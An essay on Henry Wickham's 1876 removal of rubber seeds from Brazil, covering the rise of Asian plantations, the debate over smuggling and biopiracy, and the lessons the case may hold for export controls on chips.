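# Henry Wickham's 1876 rubber seeds as a lesson on how technological chokepoints erode

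## How rubber growing moved from the Amazon to Asia, 1876 to 1914

In June 1876 the Englishman Henry Wickham landed in England with some 70,000 seeds of *Hevea brasiliensis* (Hevea), the Amazonian tree that yields most of the world's natural rubber. He took them to the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, in London, where gardeners raised seedlings for the British colonies in Asia. Brazil was then the world's largest seller of rubber. By 1914 plantations in Malaya, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) had overtaken it, and Asia has kept the lead since.

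People often cite this story when they argue about how long a country can keep a vital input to itself, lately in connection with advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain where one country or a few firms control something that others need and cannot quickly replace. Brazil's hold on rubber fits this definition only loosely, since other countries sold rubber too. An export control is a government rule that bans, or requires a license for, the sale or transfer of specified goods or knowledge abroad.

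### Wild rubber and Brazil's share of it

Raw rubber turns soft and sticky in heat and stiff in cold, and after long immersion it absorbs as much as a quarter of its weight in water. In 1839 the American inventor Charles Goodyear found that combining it with sulphur, a process called vulcanisation, corrects these faults. Lock (1913), in *Rubber and Rubber Planting*, explained that vulcanised rubber keeps its properties almost unchanged between the freezing and boiling points of water. Manufacturers could vary the amount of sulphur to make anything from soft elastic to hard vulcanite. Engineers wanted rubber for belts, hoses, gaskets and cable insulation, and railways wanted it for buffers. The public wanted waterproof shoes and, later, bicycle tyres.

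Almost all of this was wild rubber, which tappers took from trees scattered through natural forest. Hevea is hard to spot among other trees. A report by W. A. Churchill, a British consul, in the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew's *Selected Papers from the Kew Bulletin* (1906) describes people who had lived for years at the centres of the industry without noticing the tree. Each tapper worked 100 to 150 trees along a winding path through the undergrowth. He set out at sunrise and went round twice, first to gash each trunk with a hatchet and fix small cups under the cuts, then to collect the latex, the milky fluid that contains the rubber. On each later visit he made a new row of gashes below the last, reaching the ground after about 35 tapping days. Back at his hut he poured the latex in layers over a paddle turning in the smoke of burning palm nuts, until he had a ball of 50 to 100 pounds.

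The hatchet cut an inch or more into the wood, and trees cut this way for years gave little latex and eventually died. Churchill reported that tappers had exhausted the whole district of Cametá in about forty years. He nevertheless wrote that the best authorities thought the supply inexhaustible, because Hevea continually renewed itself in the forest. He estimated that the rubber country covered a million square miles or more, with many districts still untapped.

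Estimates of Brazil's share of the world's rubber vary, but the defensible range is half to two-thirds. Lock put it at about half before the plantations came. Fernandes (2009), in *Institutions, Geography and Market Power*, used British and American trade returns and found that Brazil supplied around 60 percent of the two countries' rubber imports between 1870 and 1910, though that figure probably includes some Bolivian and other rubber shipped through the Brazilian port of Belém. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* gives roughly two-thirds for 1900. *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*, by the economic historians Frank and Musacchio, gives almost ninety percent and describes the Amazon countries as the only exporters until the turn of the century. That cannot be right for the later decades, because according to Lock, British India exported a thousand tons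 as early as 1873 and the Congo State two thousand in 1897.

Brazil had the best rubber. Buyers measured every other grade against fine Pará, the smoked Hevea rubber named after the province around Belém, and they could not make every article equally well from African or Asian substitutes. But there was no legal monopoly. Many tappers, traders and export houses, several of them British or American, competed for the business. The Brazilian authorities taxed the rubber, at nearly 20 percent of its value by Lock's time.

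### Kew's plan and Wickham's seeds

Thomas Hancock, an English rubber manufacturer, proposed planting the tree in the East and West Indies in 1834, 42 years before Wickham's seeds, because he was already having trouble getting enough raw material. By 1850 he was publicly complaining about reliance on Brazil. According to *The seeds of discord*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, William Hooker, then director of Kew, offered to help anyone who would carry the tree to British territory. But the government took no interest, and the price of rubber was not yet high enough to justify the effort.

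Clements Markham revived the scheme about 1870. He held an important post at the India Office, the London department that governed British India, and he had a precedent. Ten years earlier the British had moved cinchona, the Andean tree whose bark yields quinine, to plantations in the East. The botanist James Collins wrote a report on rubber trees for the project in 1872, and the India Office set aside money for seeds or cuttings in 1873. Joseph Hooker, who had succeeded his father at Kew, supplied the glasshouses and gardeners.

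The first attempt failed. A packet of Hevea seeds reached Kew in 1873, but only a dozen germinated, and every seedling died. Lock believed that Collins had brought the seeds. AgWeb's *Seed Wars*, an article in the American farm press, credits Charles Farris, who supposedly hid 2,000 seeds inside two stuffed crocodiles.

Hevea seeds were hard to transport. Unlike most crop seeds, which can dry out and lie dormant for months, they die if they dry, and their oily interior soon spoils if they stay moist in tropical heat. Botanists in Ceylon later advised sowing them within a week of their fall from the tree, and warned that on longer voyages most died even when packed in charcoal. Kew, however, recorded that 95 percent of seeds sent from Ceylon in plain canvas bags had germinated, and held that sound seeds should survive three weeks' travel if packed within a day or two of gathering. Anyone bringing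 seeds from the middle Amazon to London therefore needed to gather a great many, pack them fresh and ship them quickly.

Wickham offered the last of these. He had settled near Santarém, where the river Tapajós joins the Amazon, had failed as a planter, and wrote regularly to Kew. The India Office commissioned him to collect seed. European Rubber Journal gives the price as £10 per thousand. The India Office paid by quantity and bore the risk of dead seed. For 70,000 seeds he would have earned about £700, a little under half of the £1,505 the Government of India spent on the whole enterprise.

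By the usual account, luck let Wickham move the seeds quickly. An ocean-going steamer, the *Amazonas*, lay in the river with no return cargo after the agents in charge of its freight had abandoned it. Wickham chartered it in the name of the Government of India and pressed everyone he could find into gathering seeds. He packed them between wild banana leaves in cane baskets and took them down the river and across the Atlantic. They passed the Brazilian port authorities as botanical specimens, which is the origin of the dispute over whether he stole them. Many of the vivid details come from Wickham himself, who told the story decades later and embellished it. European Rubber Journal accepts that he chartered the ship but blames him for some of the legends around it.

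### How many seeds lived, and where they went

According to Oxford University Herbaria's *Hevea brasiliensis*, Wickham handed the seeds to Hooker early on 14 June 1876. Gardeners had sown them by the following day. Fewer than 4 percent germinated. The best-documented count is about 2,700 plants, though Frank and Musacchio give 2,800. On 12 August Kew sent most of them to Ceylon with a gardener, in 38 Wardian cases (39 according to Lock), glazed boxes in which plants can survive a long sea voyage. *Analysis of Genetic Diversity and Resistance to Foliar Pathogens Based on Genotyping-by-Sequencing*, a paper on the genetics of the modern crop, puts the shipment at 1,919 plants, which Kew rounds to "about 2,000". Nine in ten arrived in good condition. Another consignment in 1877 brought the total sent to Ceylon to 2,119.

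India had paid for all this but got little of it at first. Hooker had pointed out that India had no accessible botanic garden in a climate hot and wet enough for the tree, so the two governments agreed to use Ceylon as the nursery. Ceylon's botanists opened a new garden for it at Henaratgoda, near Colombo. Smaller lots went elsewhere, including 18 plants for the Dutch in Java, of which two survived.

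The evidence on Singapore conflicts. The same genetics paper reports that the 50 plants Kew first sent all died and that the 22 it sent next all survived. Frank and Musacchio date the arrival of the 22 to 1877. But that year the superintendent at Singapore, a Mr Murton, wrote that the climate evidently suited Hevea, judging by the progress of "the plants sent last year". Either a few of the 50 were still alive when he wrote, or someone has confused the two shipments. In every account, Singapore began with very few trees. Some of the stock went on to Perak, in the Malay Peninsula, where trees stood 12 to 14 feet high by 1879.

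### Wickham's trees or Cross's?

Robert Cross, a gardener who had already brought back rubber plants from Panama, also collected Hevea. The India Office had sent him to fetch live plants in case no seed survived the journey. According to an account reprinted by the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, Cross reached Kew on 21 November 1876. Scarcely three percent of his plants could be saved, but gardeners propagated about 100 from the survivors and sent these to Ceylon. The account, written in 1881, describes Cross's part in the business as "a very small one". Writing in 1913, Lock conceded that only a few of Cross's seedlings had lived, but thought that a considerable number of trees on the Eastern estates must by then descend directly from them.

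The case for Cross can be taken further than Lock took it. The 22 plants for Singapore left Kew in 1877, when Kew had stock from both Cross and Wickham, and the Malayan industry grew up around Singapore. If those 22 were Cross's, he deserves much of the credit that Wickham has received. The 22 certainly left descendants, since the trees in Perak were bearing some 25,000 seeds a year by the late 1890s.

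Even so, the Asian crop is probably mostly Wickham's, with some admixture of Cross's. Ceylon is the only recorded destination for Cross's progeny, and Wickham's seedlings outnumbered them there by about nineteen to one. Singapore did not depend on its 22 plants for long, because Ceylon sent it 11,500 seeds in 1888, seven years before commercial planting began in the Malay States. Genetics has not settled the matter. According to *Chromosome-level wild Hevea brasiliensis genome provides new tools for genomic-assisted breeding*, most clones that growers in Southeast Asia now favour belong to the "Wickham germplasm" and descend from nine founding trees. This shows how narrow the genetic base was, but not whether those trees came from Wickham's collection or Cross's.

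Cross's one clear influence on the early plantations was bad advice about where to plant. In his report, summarised by O'Brien in *Investigation into the India-rubber Trees of Brazil, 1877*, he correctly named Malaya, Burma, Ceylon and southern India as suitable countries, but he recommended swamps, lagoons and land subject to flooding. Planters who followed him found that floods killed their trees. Wickham assured Lock that his own seeds had come from forest plateaux well above the river.

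### Twenty years in the garden

The trees did well in Ceylon, but planters took very little notice of them. Henry Trimen, who ran the island's botanic gardens from 1880, saw the first flowers in 1881 and began tapping a single large tree regularly in 1888. It gave a little under two pounds of dry rubber that year and more than three in 1894, and London brokers judged a sample very good. Trimen urged planters to grow rubber from 1888. Ceylon had about 300 acres of it in 1890 and about 1,750 in 1900. Malaya had 350 acres in 1897.

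Planters had good reasons to hold back. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, growers did not agree until about 1890 that Hevea was the right tree, and they tried several other species that yield rubber. Ceylon's botanists also advised against tapping any trunk less than two feet around, so most of a plantation would earn nothing for about ten years. They estimated that 300 acres would by then have cost at least 110,000 rupees, including interest. They forecast a 27 percent return on that outlay, but they based the forecast on a handful of garden trees, and an earlier calculation for widely spaced trees had shown a return too low to interest private planters. Nobody in 1890 could have known how cars would affect the price of rubber.

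Growers also lacked a way to tap a tree for decades without ruining it. Trimen's men had used a hammer and chisel, in imitation of Amazonian practice. Henry Ridley, who became director of the Singapore Botanic Gardens in 1888, found a better method and had refined it by about 1895. The vessels that carry latex lie in the inner bark, just outside the cambium, the thin layer of cells that produces new bark and wood. A cut that stops short of the cambium heals quickly, whereas the Amazonian hatchet cut through it. Ridley's tapper cut a shallow sloping groove in the bark. At the next visit, he pared a sliver from the edge of the groove instead of making a new cut, which reopened the vessels and restarted the flow. Several such grooves ran into one vertical channel in a herringbone pattern, with a cup at the bottom. Lock described estates that took fifteen parings to the inch, so that twelve inches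 of bark lasted a year of tapping on alternate days, while fresh bark grew over the part already used.

Ridley urged Malaya's coffee planters to grow the tree and use this method so persistently that they called him "Mad Ridley". They slowly accepted his advice after a Chinese landowner, Tan Chay Yan, successfully grew forty acres of rubber in the late 1890s.

### The tyre boom and the year the plantations overtook the forest

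Demand for tyres persuaded planters in Asia to grow rubber on a large scale, which botanists had been unable to do. Dunlop introduced the pneumatic bicycle tyre in 1888, manufacturers fitted pneumatic tyres to motor cars from 1896, and after 1900 demand for rubber grew faster than tappers could reach new trees. The price of Fine Pará rubber rose from two shillings a pound in 1878 to 5s 8d in 1905 and 12s 9d in April 1910. Ceylon's rubber plantations expanded from 11,000 acres in 1904 to 100,000 by the end of 1906, and the Malay States added more than 70,000 acres a year between 1905 and 1911. Companies registered in Britain from 1907 to 1911 to grow rubber had a paid-up capital of about £60 million.

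Trees planted in the rush of 1906 gave good rubber in 1912 or later, so output surged some years after the investment. The table *Exports (quantity, value and average unit value) of Rubber and Tin* shows that Malaya exported 130 tons of rubber in 1905, 6,313 in 1910 and 33,378 in 1913, and that the average price per ton in 1913 was about a third of its 1910 level.

| Year | Plantation rubber (tons) | All wild rubber (tons) | Brazil's part of the wild total (tons) | Source |
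|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4 | 53,886 | 26,750 | 1914-1918-online |
| 1910 | about 8,000 (Ceylon and Malaya only) | about 60,000 | 38,200 | Lock; *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* |
| 1913 | 47,618 | 60,822 | 39,370 | *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* |
| 1915 | 107,860 | 50,836 | 37,220 | 1914-1918-online |

The rows do not match perfectly. For 1900, the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives a world total of nearly 54,000 tons, while the *Survey* gives 40,000 tons of clean, dry rubber. Wild rubber held a good deal of water, and statisticians differed over whether to count it. The order of events is still clear enough. Plantation output passed Brazil's in 1913, but not total wild output, because Africa and Central America still supplied over 21,000 tons. By 1915 it was far ahead of all wild rubber. The figures for 1914 have to be estimated. Steady growth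 from 1913 to 1915 would put plantation output at about 72,000 tons in 1914, against 50,000 to 60,000 tons of wild rubber, so plantation output very probably overtook wild output that year.

Brazil produced nearly 50% more rubber in 1913 than in 1900. It lost its lead because the market grew much faster than its output, and Asia supplied the growth.

Brazil lost first place in rubber production in 1913, 37 years after Wickham landed his seeds, and plantations outproduced all wild rubber a year later. In 1900, 24 years after the landing, plantations sent only four tons to market, so nearly all of their growth came in the final 14 years.

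## Was it theft, biopiracy or lawful plant exchange?

Wickham's accusers and defenders often judge different things. Whether he smuggled the seeds depends on Brazilian law in 1876 and on what he told the customs officers at Belém. Biopiracy is a moral charge that can apply even if no law was broken. It means taking biological material, or knowledge about it, for gain without getting consent from or paying the country or people it came from.

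### Wickham's own story

The main evidence that Wickham smuggled the seeds is his own account. In an interview with Lloyd's News in London, reprinted in 1911 as *Rubber Romance* (Papers Past, an online archive of New Zealand newspapers), he said that the Brazilian government was trying to keep the trees secret and was "quite certain to forbid the export of any seeds". His ship had to clear customs at Belém, so he took the British consul with him to see the head of the customs house. Wickham told the official that the ship carried delicate botanical specimens for Queen Victoria's garden at Kew, and the official let him go. According to Global Trade's *Bouncing Around*, Wickham also liked to tell audiences that he had loaded the seeds within sight of a Brazilian gunboat.

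The customs declaration is the best evidence against Wickham. What it said was true, but it left out that the specimens were 70,000 Hevea seeds and that the Government of India meant to grow them commercially. Joe Jackson thinks the number matters. In a passage from his Wickham biography, *The Thief at the End of the World*, quoted in the Washington Post's review (2008), he admits that scores of people had taken seeds before, but answers that Wickham "did not steal one seed, or even a hundred". A botanic garden that only wanted specimens would have needed very few.

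Many customs codes punish a misleading declaration even when the goods are legal, so Wickham could have been a smuggler even without a ban on exporting seeds. An AgWeb article makes roughly this argument. It concedes that no explicit Brazilian law barred the export, but accuses him of having "twisted an export license" and suggests he may have paid bribes. The University of Edinburgh's *Bio-Pirate! Henry Wickham’s Audacious Brazilian Rubber Removal*, a post by a project archivist, likewise finds that export laws did not prevent the removal but that Wickham may have misrepresented the cargo to get his licence.

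However, Wickham was an unreliable witness. In the 1911 interview he claimed that all 70,000 seeds were flourishing as plants within a fortnight, but most never germinated. The tree was not a secret either, since the whole trade already prized its rubber.

Other writers then embellished his account. He had spoken of a ban he expected, but eleven days later another New Zealand newspaper printed Papers Past's *A Romance of Rubber*, in which the Brazilian government was already taking every precaution against export and had foiled several earlier attempts. Lock wrote in his planters' handbook that the authorities were "naturally opposed" to letting the seed out. Papers Past's *The Rubber Trade*, a 1924 summary of an official-sounding history of the Empire's resources, described "something not unlike a smuggling exploit" but claimed only that people had feared a prohibition.

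Wickham had good reason to encourage all this. He had failed as a planter in Brazil, and he failed again in Queensland, British Honduras and Papua. His one success was the seeds, and by 1911 they had made other men rich. That year the rubber growers voted him £1,000 and later an annuity of £400, according to European Rubber Journal. American companies eventually gave him £6,000 and the Federated Malay States £8,000, and he was knighted in 1920. A man who had merely bought seeds and cleared them through customs would have had a weaker claim to gratitude. Henry Ridley, who had spent years persuading Malaya to plant rubber, saw Wickham as such a man and thought he was "jolly well paid for a little job", according to The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law.

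### The law and the customs house

The historian Warren Dean examined the records for his book *Brazil and the Struggle for Rubber* (1987) and rejected the theft story. In his 1989 São Paulo lecture, *A Botânica e a Política Imperial*, Dean said that after independence the Brazilian government kept control of naval timber and brazilwood for some years but freed the rest of the plant trade. It did not restrict the import or export of seeds. European dealers felled whole forests to get rare orchids, apparently without any official interference.

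Dean called Wickham's version fanciful and pointed out that he had spent almost a year on the collection. Wickham must have spent most of that year preparing, because Hevea seeds gathered so early would have died before they reached England. Even so, a year's work does not suggest a raid. In the book, Dean adds that Wickham had permission from the people who ran the rubber groves, so this was not theft in the ordinary sense of taking an owner's property. Dean also doubts that a foreigner could have hired local people to gather so many seeds in broad daylight without the authorities hearing of it. The cargo was bulky. AgWeb puts its weight at nearly one and a half tons and reports an estimate of up to fifty baskets.

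Wickham may well have described the cargo so vaguely because he believed that Brazil would stop him if it knew what he was carrying. But even if he was entitled to clearance, he needed it quickly. If the customs chief had held the ship for a few weeks while awaiting instructions from Rio de Janeiro, the seeds would have spoiled, whatever the answer.

Customs officers had some authority over foreign ships. The Gazette, the British government's official journal, printed a translation of the decree that set customs and police regulations for the Amazon when Brazil opened it to foreign shipping in September 1867. European Rubber Journal goes further than Dean, saying that, "far from smuggling", Wickham asked the customs office for help and received priority clearance. Pesquisa FAPESP mentions a "Baron of S.", probably the customs chief, who was "very understanding".

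This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the official described as helpful and the one described as deceived are the same man in the same conversation, and the detailed account of it comes from Wickham. Either the official understood what was on board and approved its export, or Wickham misled him by leaving things out, but nobody has shown which.

The law is clearer, and Jackson's own chronology supports Dean here. The state of Amazonas first put a heavy export tax on rubber seeds in 1884, eight years after Wickham left, and Brazil banned their export entirely in 1918, after Asian plantations had overtaken it. These measures are what one would expect if the authorities had seen no need for a rule in 1876, though they don't prove that none existed. No treaty or other international rule of the time gave a country ownership of the species that grew there, although some Brazilians later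 called the export "hardly defensible in international law".

On the available evidence, Wickham exported the seeds lawfully, perhaps after misleading a customs officer, but this does not mean that Brazil agreed to the transfer. The India Office commissioned and paid for the seeds, but nothing indicates that it asked the Brazilian government for them. The transfer was therefore formal only on the British side, whereas *W is for Wickham*, an article by Abu Hassan and Ong for a Malaysian museum, presents the alternative to smuggling as a formal exchange between governments. Dean, quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, commented that the British did not defy the Brazilian government but behaved as if it did not exist.

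### Consent and benefit

Brazil's grievance today rests mainly on that failure to ask. A foreign power took the seeds it needed to compete with one of Brazil's main exports and paid Brazil nothing. Some writers therefore call Wickham's collection the "original act of biopiracy", a phrase that *Digitising biopiracy*, a paper on the governance of plant genetic resources, traces to earlier literature.

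The peoples of the Amazon have a separate claim. They were already tapping wild trees when Europeans first observed the practice in the eighteenth century, and the English botanist Richard Spruce published a description of their methods in London in 1855. Wickham learned to collect latex from local people on the Orinoco before he settled in Brazil. By his own account, Tapuyo Indians gathered the seeds in the forest with him, and women from their villages wove the baskets. *Digitising biopiracy* credits his years among local people with teaching him what the seeds needed to survive. The lists of his rewards mention no share for anyone who helped him.

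It is hard to say how much this knowledge was worth to the plantations, which relied on Amazonians' discovery of which tree gave the best rubber but gave up their way of tapping it. It is harder still to treat Brazil as the natural representative of these peoples. Oxford University Herbaria puts the deaths in the wild rubber trade of the Amazon and the Congo in the millions. A payment to Brazil in 1876 would have gone to a state whose rubber merchants profited from that trade, and probably none of it would have reached the Tapuyo.

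British promoters of the transfer also had a moral argument. The historian Emma Reisz, interviewed by Pesquisa FAPESP, traces it to natural theology, the attempt to read God's purposes in nature. On this view, mankind had lost the unity of the Garden of Eden and free trade could reunite its scattered riches, so taking seeds could be a noble act. In 1851 the rubber manufacturer Macintosh & Co. gave Prince Albert a slab of rubber inscribed with lines by the poet William Cowper about commerce joining all the branches of mankind. An official report made a practical argument, warning that one of mankind's assets was at the mercy of any drunken rubber collector who might destroy the trees in his path.

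The fear of losing the tree was exaggerated but not absurd, since tappers had exhausted whole districts. The claim to be acting for mankind is more doubtful. Britain had wanted cinchona largely to protect its soldiers from malaria, and it wanted rubber in its own territory. Jackson argues that the seeds gave Britain the first global monopoly of a strategic resource. But Kew sent a few plants to the Dutch, who became serious competitors. Buyers everywhere eventually gained from the larger supply. The IPKat concludes that the world was probably better off, although some countries and regions lost. That is a fair judgement of the benefits, but it doesn't settle whether Britain should have asked first.

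### Brazil's imported crops

Defenders of the transfer reply that Brazil did the same. Its sugar cane, coffee and cattle all originally came from abroad, as did two later mainstays, soya and zebu cattle. The Foreign Policy Association notes that Embrapa, Brazil's public agricultural research company, adapted soya to the tropics and bred a new pasture grass from African stock for the country's savannah.

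Brazil's former rulers, the Portuguese, were sometimes unscrupulous about how they got such plants too. According to Dean, the Portuguese regent asked the governor of Goa in 1677 to send clove, cinnamon, pepper and nutmeg seeds to plant in Brazil, partly hoping to ruin the Dutch spice trade. A priest tried to smuggle a cinnamon expert out of Ceylon. In 1809 the Portuguese captured French Guiana and took sugar cane, nutmeg, cloves and breadfruit from its colonial garden.

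Kew also sent Brazil two cases of cinchona seedlings in 1869 and 135 consignments of seed, including Liberian coffee, between 1884 and 1892. Dean thought the spread of useful plants benefited all of humanity and regretted that the one person famous for it had advertised himself as a thief.

These facts make it difficult to single out Wickham. Anyone who condemns the removal of Hevea on principle should also condemn how Brazil acquired much of what its farmers grow. But the fact that countries commonly took each other's plants doesn't mean that they consented to it, and the exchange was unequal. Dean himself observed that a country without strong scientific institutions could lose a natural monopoly and get nothing back. By 1872 Rio's botanical garden was almost inoperative, while Kew directed a network of gardens across the British colonies. Brazil received many useful plants from Kew, but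 none that gave it another country's main export.

The biopiracy charge is therefore stronger than the smuggling charge, provided it covers the whole colonial system of plant transfer, including Portugal's part in it.

### What changed in 1992

For most of the following century, international practice stayed closer to the British view. Ana Flávia Granja e Barros, a professor of international relations at the University of Brasília, told Pesquisa FAPESP that before 1992 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization favoured the principle of the common good of mankind, under which natural resources should be accessible to all. Former colonies increasingly objected, as they regarded genetic diversity as a source of national wealth and a matter of national security.

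The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which nearly 200 parties have ratified, adopted their position. It recognises each state's right to control access to its genetic resources. A collector must get the state's informed consent and agree terms for sharing the benefits. Under these rules, someone repeating Wickham's collection today would need Brazil's permission before gathering the seeds, and a vague customs declaration would not count as permission.

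The convention is not retroactive, so Wickham did not break it by exporting seeds in 1876. That only partly answers the moral charge, because if taking a country's plants without consent is wrong, it was already wrong before governments signed a treaty. The better defence is that few people in 1876, in Brazil or elsewhere, thought taking seeds required consent.

Countries could already agree on such transfers before the convention. Dean cites a shipment of about 18,000 Hevea seeds to Malaysia and Ivory Coast as an exchange that scientific and administrative bodies had arranged. The printed lecture dates it to 1881, apparently a misprint for 1981, since he offers it as a contemporary example.

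Stricter rules have had drawbacks. The IPKat reports that bureaucracy can impede botanists and that India's strict reading of the convention restricts seed sharing. In 2009, Barros described Brazil's access law as very inflexible and worried that researchers would either go elsewhere or collect without permission. The journalist Joshua Hammer, whom the Foreign Policy Association cites, traces Brazil's strictness to the memory of Wickham.

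### Did Brazil have a control to evade?

Wickham probably did not break a ban on exporting rubber seeds, since no one has found a rule in force in 1876 that singled out Hevea seeds. Brazil did have a customs house that could have enforced one, and Wickham may have needed its clearance, as any shipper would.

Other governments had done more to protect valuable plants. The Dutch sent an expedition to the Malabar coast of India in 1661 to destroy their competitors' cinnamon, and guarded the Moluccas so closely that the Portuguese could not get cloves there. But Dean thought all bans on moving genetic material were useless, because seeds are as easy to carry as gold coins or precious stones. He may have been right about rubber, but Brazil did not test this. Wickham's success shows what can happen when a country leaves a valuable export unguarded, but it cannot show how long a serious ban would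 have held.

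## What the history of rubber shows about how chokepoints erode

Brazil never seriously tried to stop Hevea seeds from leaving the country, so the claim that chokepoints always fail needs evidence from other cases too.

### The argument that every chokepoint fails

Marcus Ji, who writes in Chinese on economic history, makes the argument most fully in an essay that The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, adapted into English. Ji separates the motive for breaking a monopoly, which is profit, from the means, such as a living seed, a copied formula or a substitute. In Ji's view, the profit motive has not weakened in two thousand years, while the cost of the means changes with technology. That cost determines how long a monopoly lasts but not whether it falls. Ji counts rubber among the monopolies that fell.

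Tea is Ji's best example. China kept foreigners out of its tea districts, and anyone who smuggled seeds or leaked the process risked execution. Then the Wardian case made it possible to ship live plants, and in 1848 the East India Company hired the Scottish botanist Robert Fortune to enter the districts in disguise. He brought out nearly 20,000 seedlings and some skilled tea-makers. Most of his plants died in India, but growers there succeeded with a native variety from Assam and the tea-makers' tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is learned by practice and hard to write down. By the 1890s, some forty years after Fortune set out, India supplied about 90 percent of Britain's tea. Rubber took about as long, at 37 years.

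Other writers have applied the same reasoning to chips. *Chips, silk and paper*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in BusinessWorld in September 2023, after a new Huawei phone turned out to contain an advanced Chinese-made chip, argues that commerce almost always forces technological secrets out. It says the secrets of making silk and paper left China through trade, smuggling and war. In *How (and how not) to protect intellectual property*, Kressel adds the examples of Venetian glass, whose makers faced death if they emigrated, and the steam engines that Britain tried to keep from foreign competitors. He concludes that American leadership in chips depends more on innovation than on controls.

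Quinine is a closer parallel to rubber, and it supports the same conclusion. According to AgWeb, the Andean countries banned exports of cinchona, but in 1861 Richard Spruce still got 100,000 seeds and 637 seedlings over the mountains to a port in Ecuador. Britain soon lost its lead in quinine, after Charles Ledger smuggled out a better variety.

Neither Kressel nor the Bloomberg columnist mentions rubber, and Ji does not mention Wickham. Published arguments that apply Wickham's case by name to chips or AI seem very scarce, if any exist. AgWeb compares Wickham with Chinese thieves of American crop seed. Sunday Magazine's *King Rubber Extends His Sway* (2025) likens rubber in 1925 to semiconductors a century later, but only because industry could not do without either.

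### Picking cases by their outcome

These lists include only cases in which the secret got out, so they cannot show how often monopolies break. None of them includes Greek fire, for instance, an incendiary naval weapon whose recipe the Byzantines guarded so well that it is now lost.

Ji does look for counterexamples among monopolies that earn at least a billion dollars a year, but explains away the ones that turn up. In Ji's account, Google and Visa last because they keep improving, drug patents because the law forbids copying, and Coca-Cola because of its brand. This makes the rule very hard to disprove. If a monopoly survives, Ji can say that it was never the relevant kind or that it has not eroded yet. Patents are an especially awkward exception, because a drug patent is meant to keep competitors out for a fixed term and then lapse, so nobody thinks it has failed when it expires.

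The delays in these examples are also long. China kept silk-making secret for hundreds of years and papermaking for about six centuries. De Beers controlled 80 to 90 percent of the world's diamonds from 1888 to the late 1990s. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival for ten or fifteen years would be glad to have any of these delays. Kressel would answer that the time is worth little unless the leader keeps innovating, but most defenders of controls could agree with that.

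Rubber is also a flawed example because the seeds alone did not end Brazil's dominance. Americas Quarterly points out that the Asian plantations also had heavy investment, state subsidies, easy transport and plenty of labour, and were free of a disease that ravaged densely planted Hevea in the Amazon. Foreign Policy Blogs (2010) therefore overstates Wickham's role when it credits him with causing the collapse of the Brazilian industry "almost single-handedly".

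### Why Brazil did not plant

Brazil had the same tree and far more seed, yet it never built a successful plantation industry. The Conversation's *Stop mythologising the Amazon* notes that writers have blamed causes ranging from tropical lethargy to defiant peasants. The more serious explanations are economic or ecological.

The economic explanation starts with labour, which was scarce in the Amazon at a time when wild rubber paid well. Barham and Coomes, in *Reinterpreting the Amazon Rubber Boom*, report that income per head in the Brazilian Amazon rose by 800 percent during the boom. Contemporaries thought planted trees would need twelve to fifteen years before anyone could tap them sustainably. A landowner who planted would therefore have had to take workers away from profitable wild trees and pay them to tend the new ones for more than a decade before those earned any money.

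Credit probably discouraged planting too. Traders advanced goods to tappers and took rubber in return, which suited the next harvest much better than a crop twelve years away. Some historians argue that foreign firms and local elites drained the region of the capital it needed. Barham and Coomes reject this, because many firms competed in the trade and a good deal of the profit stayed in the Amazon. They also doubt Barbara Weinstein's view that tappers and traders together resisted wage labour. They argue that tappers were independent because supervising men scattered through the forest cost too much. A shortage of land can hardly have been the obstacle, since Brazil could still grant a single American company 2.5 million acres in the 1920s.

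Dean thought the difficulty was mainly ecological. Wild Hevea trees live with a fungus that causes South American leaf blight. They stand so far apart that the fungus does limited damage, but in a dense plantation it spreads from tree to tree and becomes an epidemic.

Two American ventures in the 1920s come close to testing this. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia and began operations in 1926. Henry Ford began planting on his 2.5 million acres in the Amazon in 1928. Both men had ample money and land. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, describes how Ford built a Midwestern-style town called Fordlândia and managed his Brazilian workers badly. The more fundamental problem was blight, which eventually killed the trees. In 1934 the company exchanged part of its land for a new site, Belterra, where resistant trees gave little latex and the blight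 continued. Ford's grandson sold both estates back to Brazil in 1945, at a loss of about $20 million. Firestone's estate, on a continent without the blight, became the largest rubber plantation in the world and was still working almost a century later.

Liberia and Brazil differed in other ways, including their labour and governments, so this does not prove Dean right. But Southeast Asia's rubber trees had no special resistance to the fungus, and they thrived because it had not followed them. Field notes in a 2025 working paper of the same title that almost all of these trees are genetically identical to wild Brazilian ones.

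The economic and ecological explanations mostly apply to different periods. During the boom, wild rubber was so profitable that few Brazilians had reason to plant. After Asian rubber brought the price down, planting looked more urgent, but blight defeated even an investor as rich as Ford. Dean's case is strongest for these later years.

Rubber is also an unusual case because the challengers had better growing conditions than Brazil. Asian planters could grow their trees close together, which blight prevented in Brazil. Most countries trying to catch up with a technological leader have no such advantage, so other chokepoints will probably collapse less completely than Brazil's did once the key material gets out.

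### Where the 37 years went

The time between Wickham's landing and Brazil's loss of first place is easier to understand in four overlapping stages. This is one way to divide the story, not an established scheme.

| Stage | Approximate dates | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the plant | 1873 to 1877 | Seeds and seedlings died on the journey or soon after |
| Learning to grow and tap it | 1876 to 1895 | Growers had to choose a species and find a way of tapping that did not ruin the tree |
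| Scaling up | 1895 to 1911 | Planters held back until tyres raised the price |
| Waiting for trees to mature | 1905 to 1913 for the boom plantings | Each new tree needed six or seven years |

The smuggling stories all concern the first stage, getting the seeds out of Brazil, which was the shortest and probably the cheapest. Learning to grow and tap the tree took far longer. Copying the Amazonian tappers would not have shortened that learning much, so Brazil's tacit knowledge gave it little protection.

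Only the last stage had a firm minimum, the six to seven years a seedling takes to mature, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. Anyone who desperately needed Asian rubber in 1876 could have sent for more seed, planted it widely at once and tested tapping methods on the first mature trees in about 1883. A large crop by 1890 might have been possible. On that rough estimate, more than half of the actual delay came from weak demand and planters' doubts.

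Malaya is a problem for Ji's theory, in which the motive to get around a chokepoint is constant and the means decide when it happens. The means were ready there by about 1895, but a strong enough motive came only with the demand for tyres, which neither Brazil nor Kew controlled.

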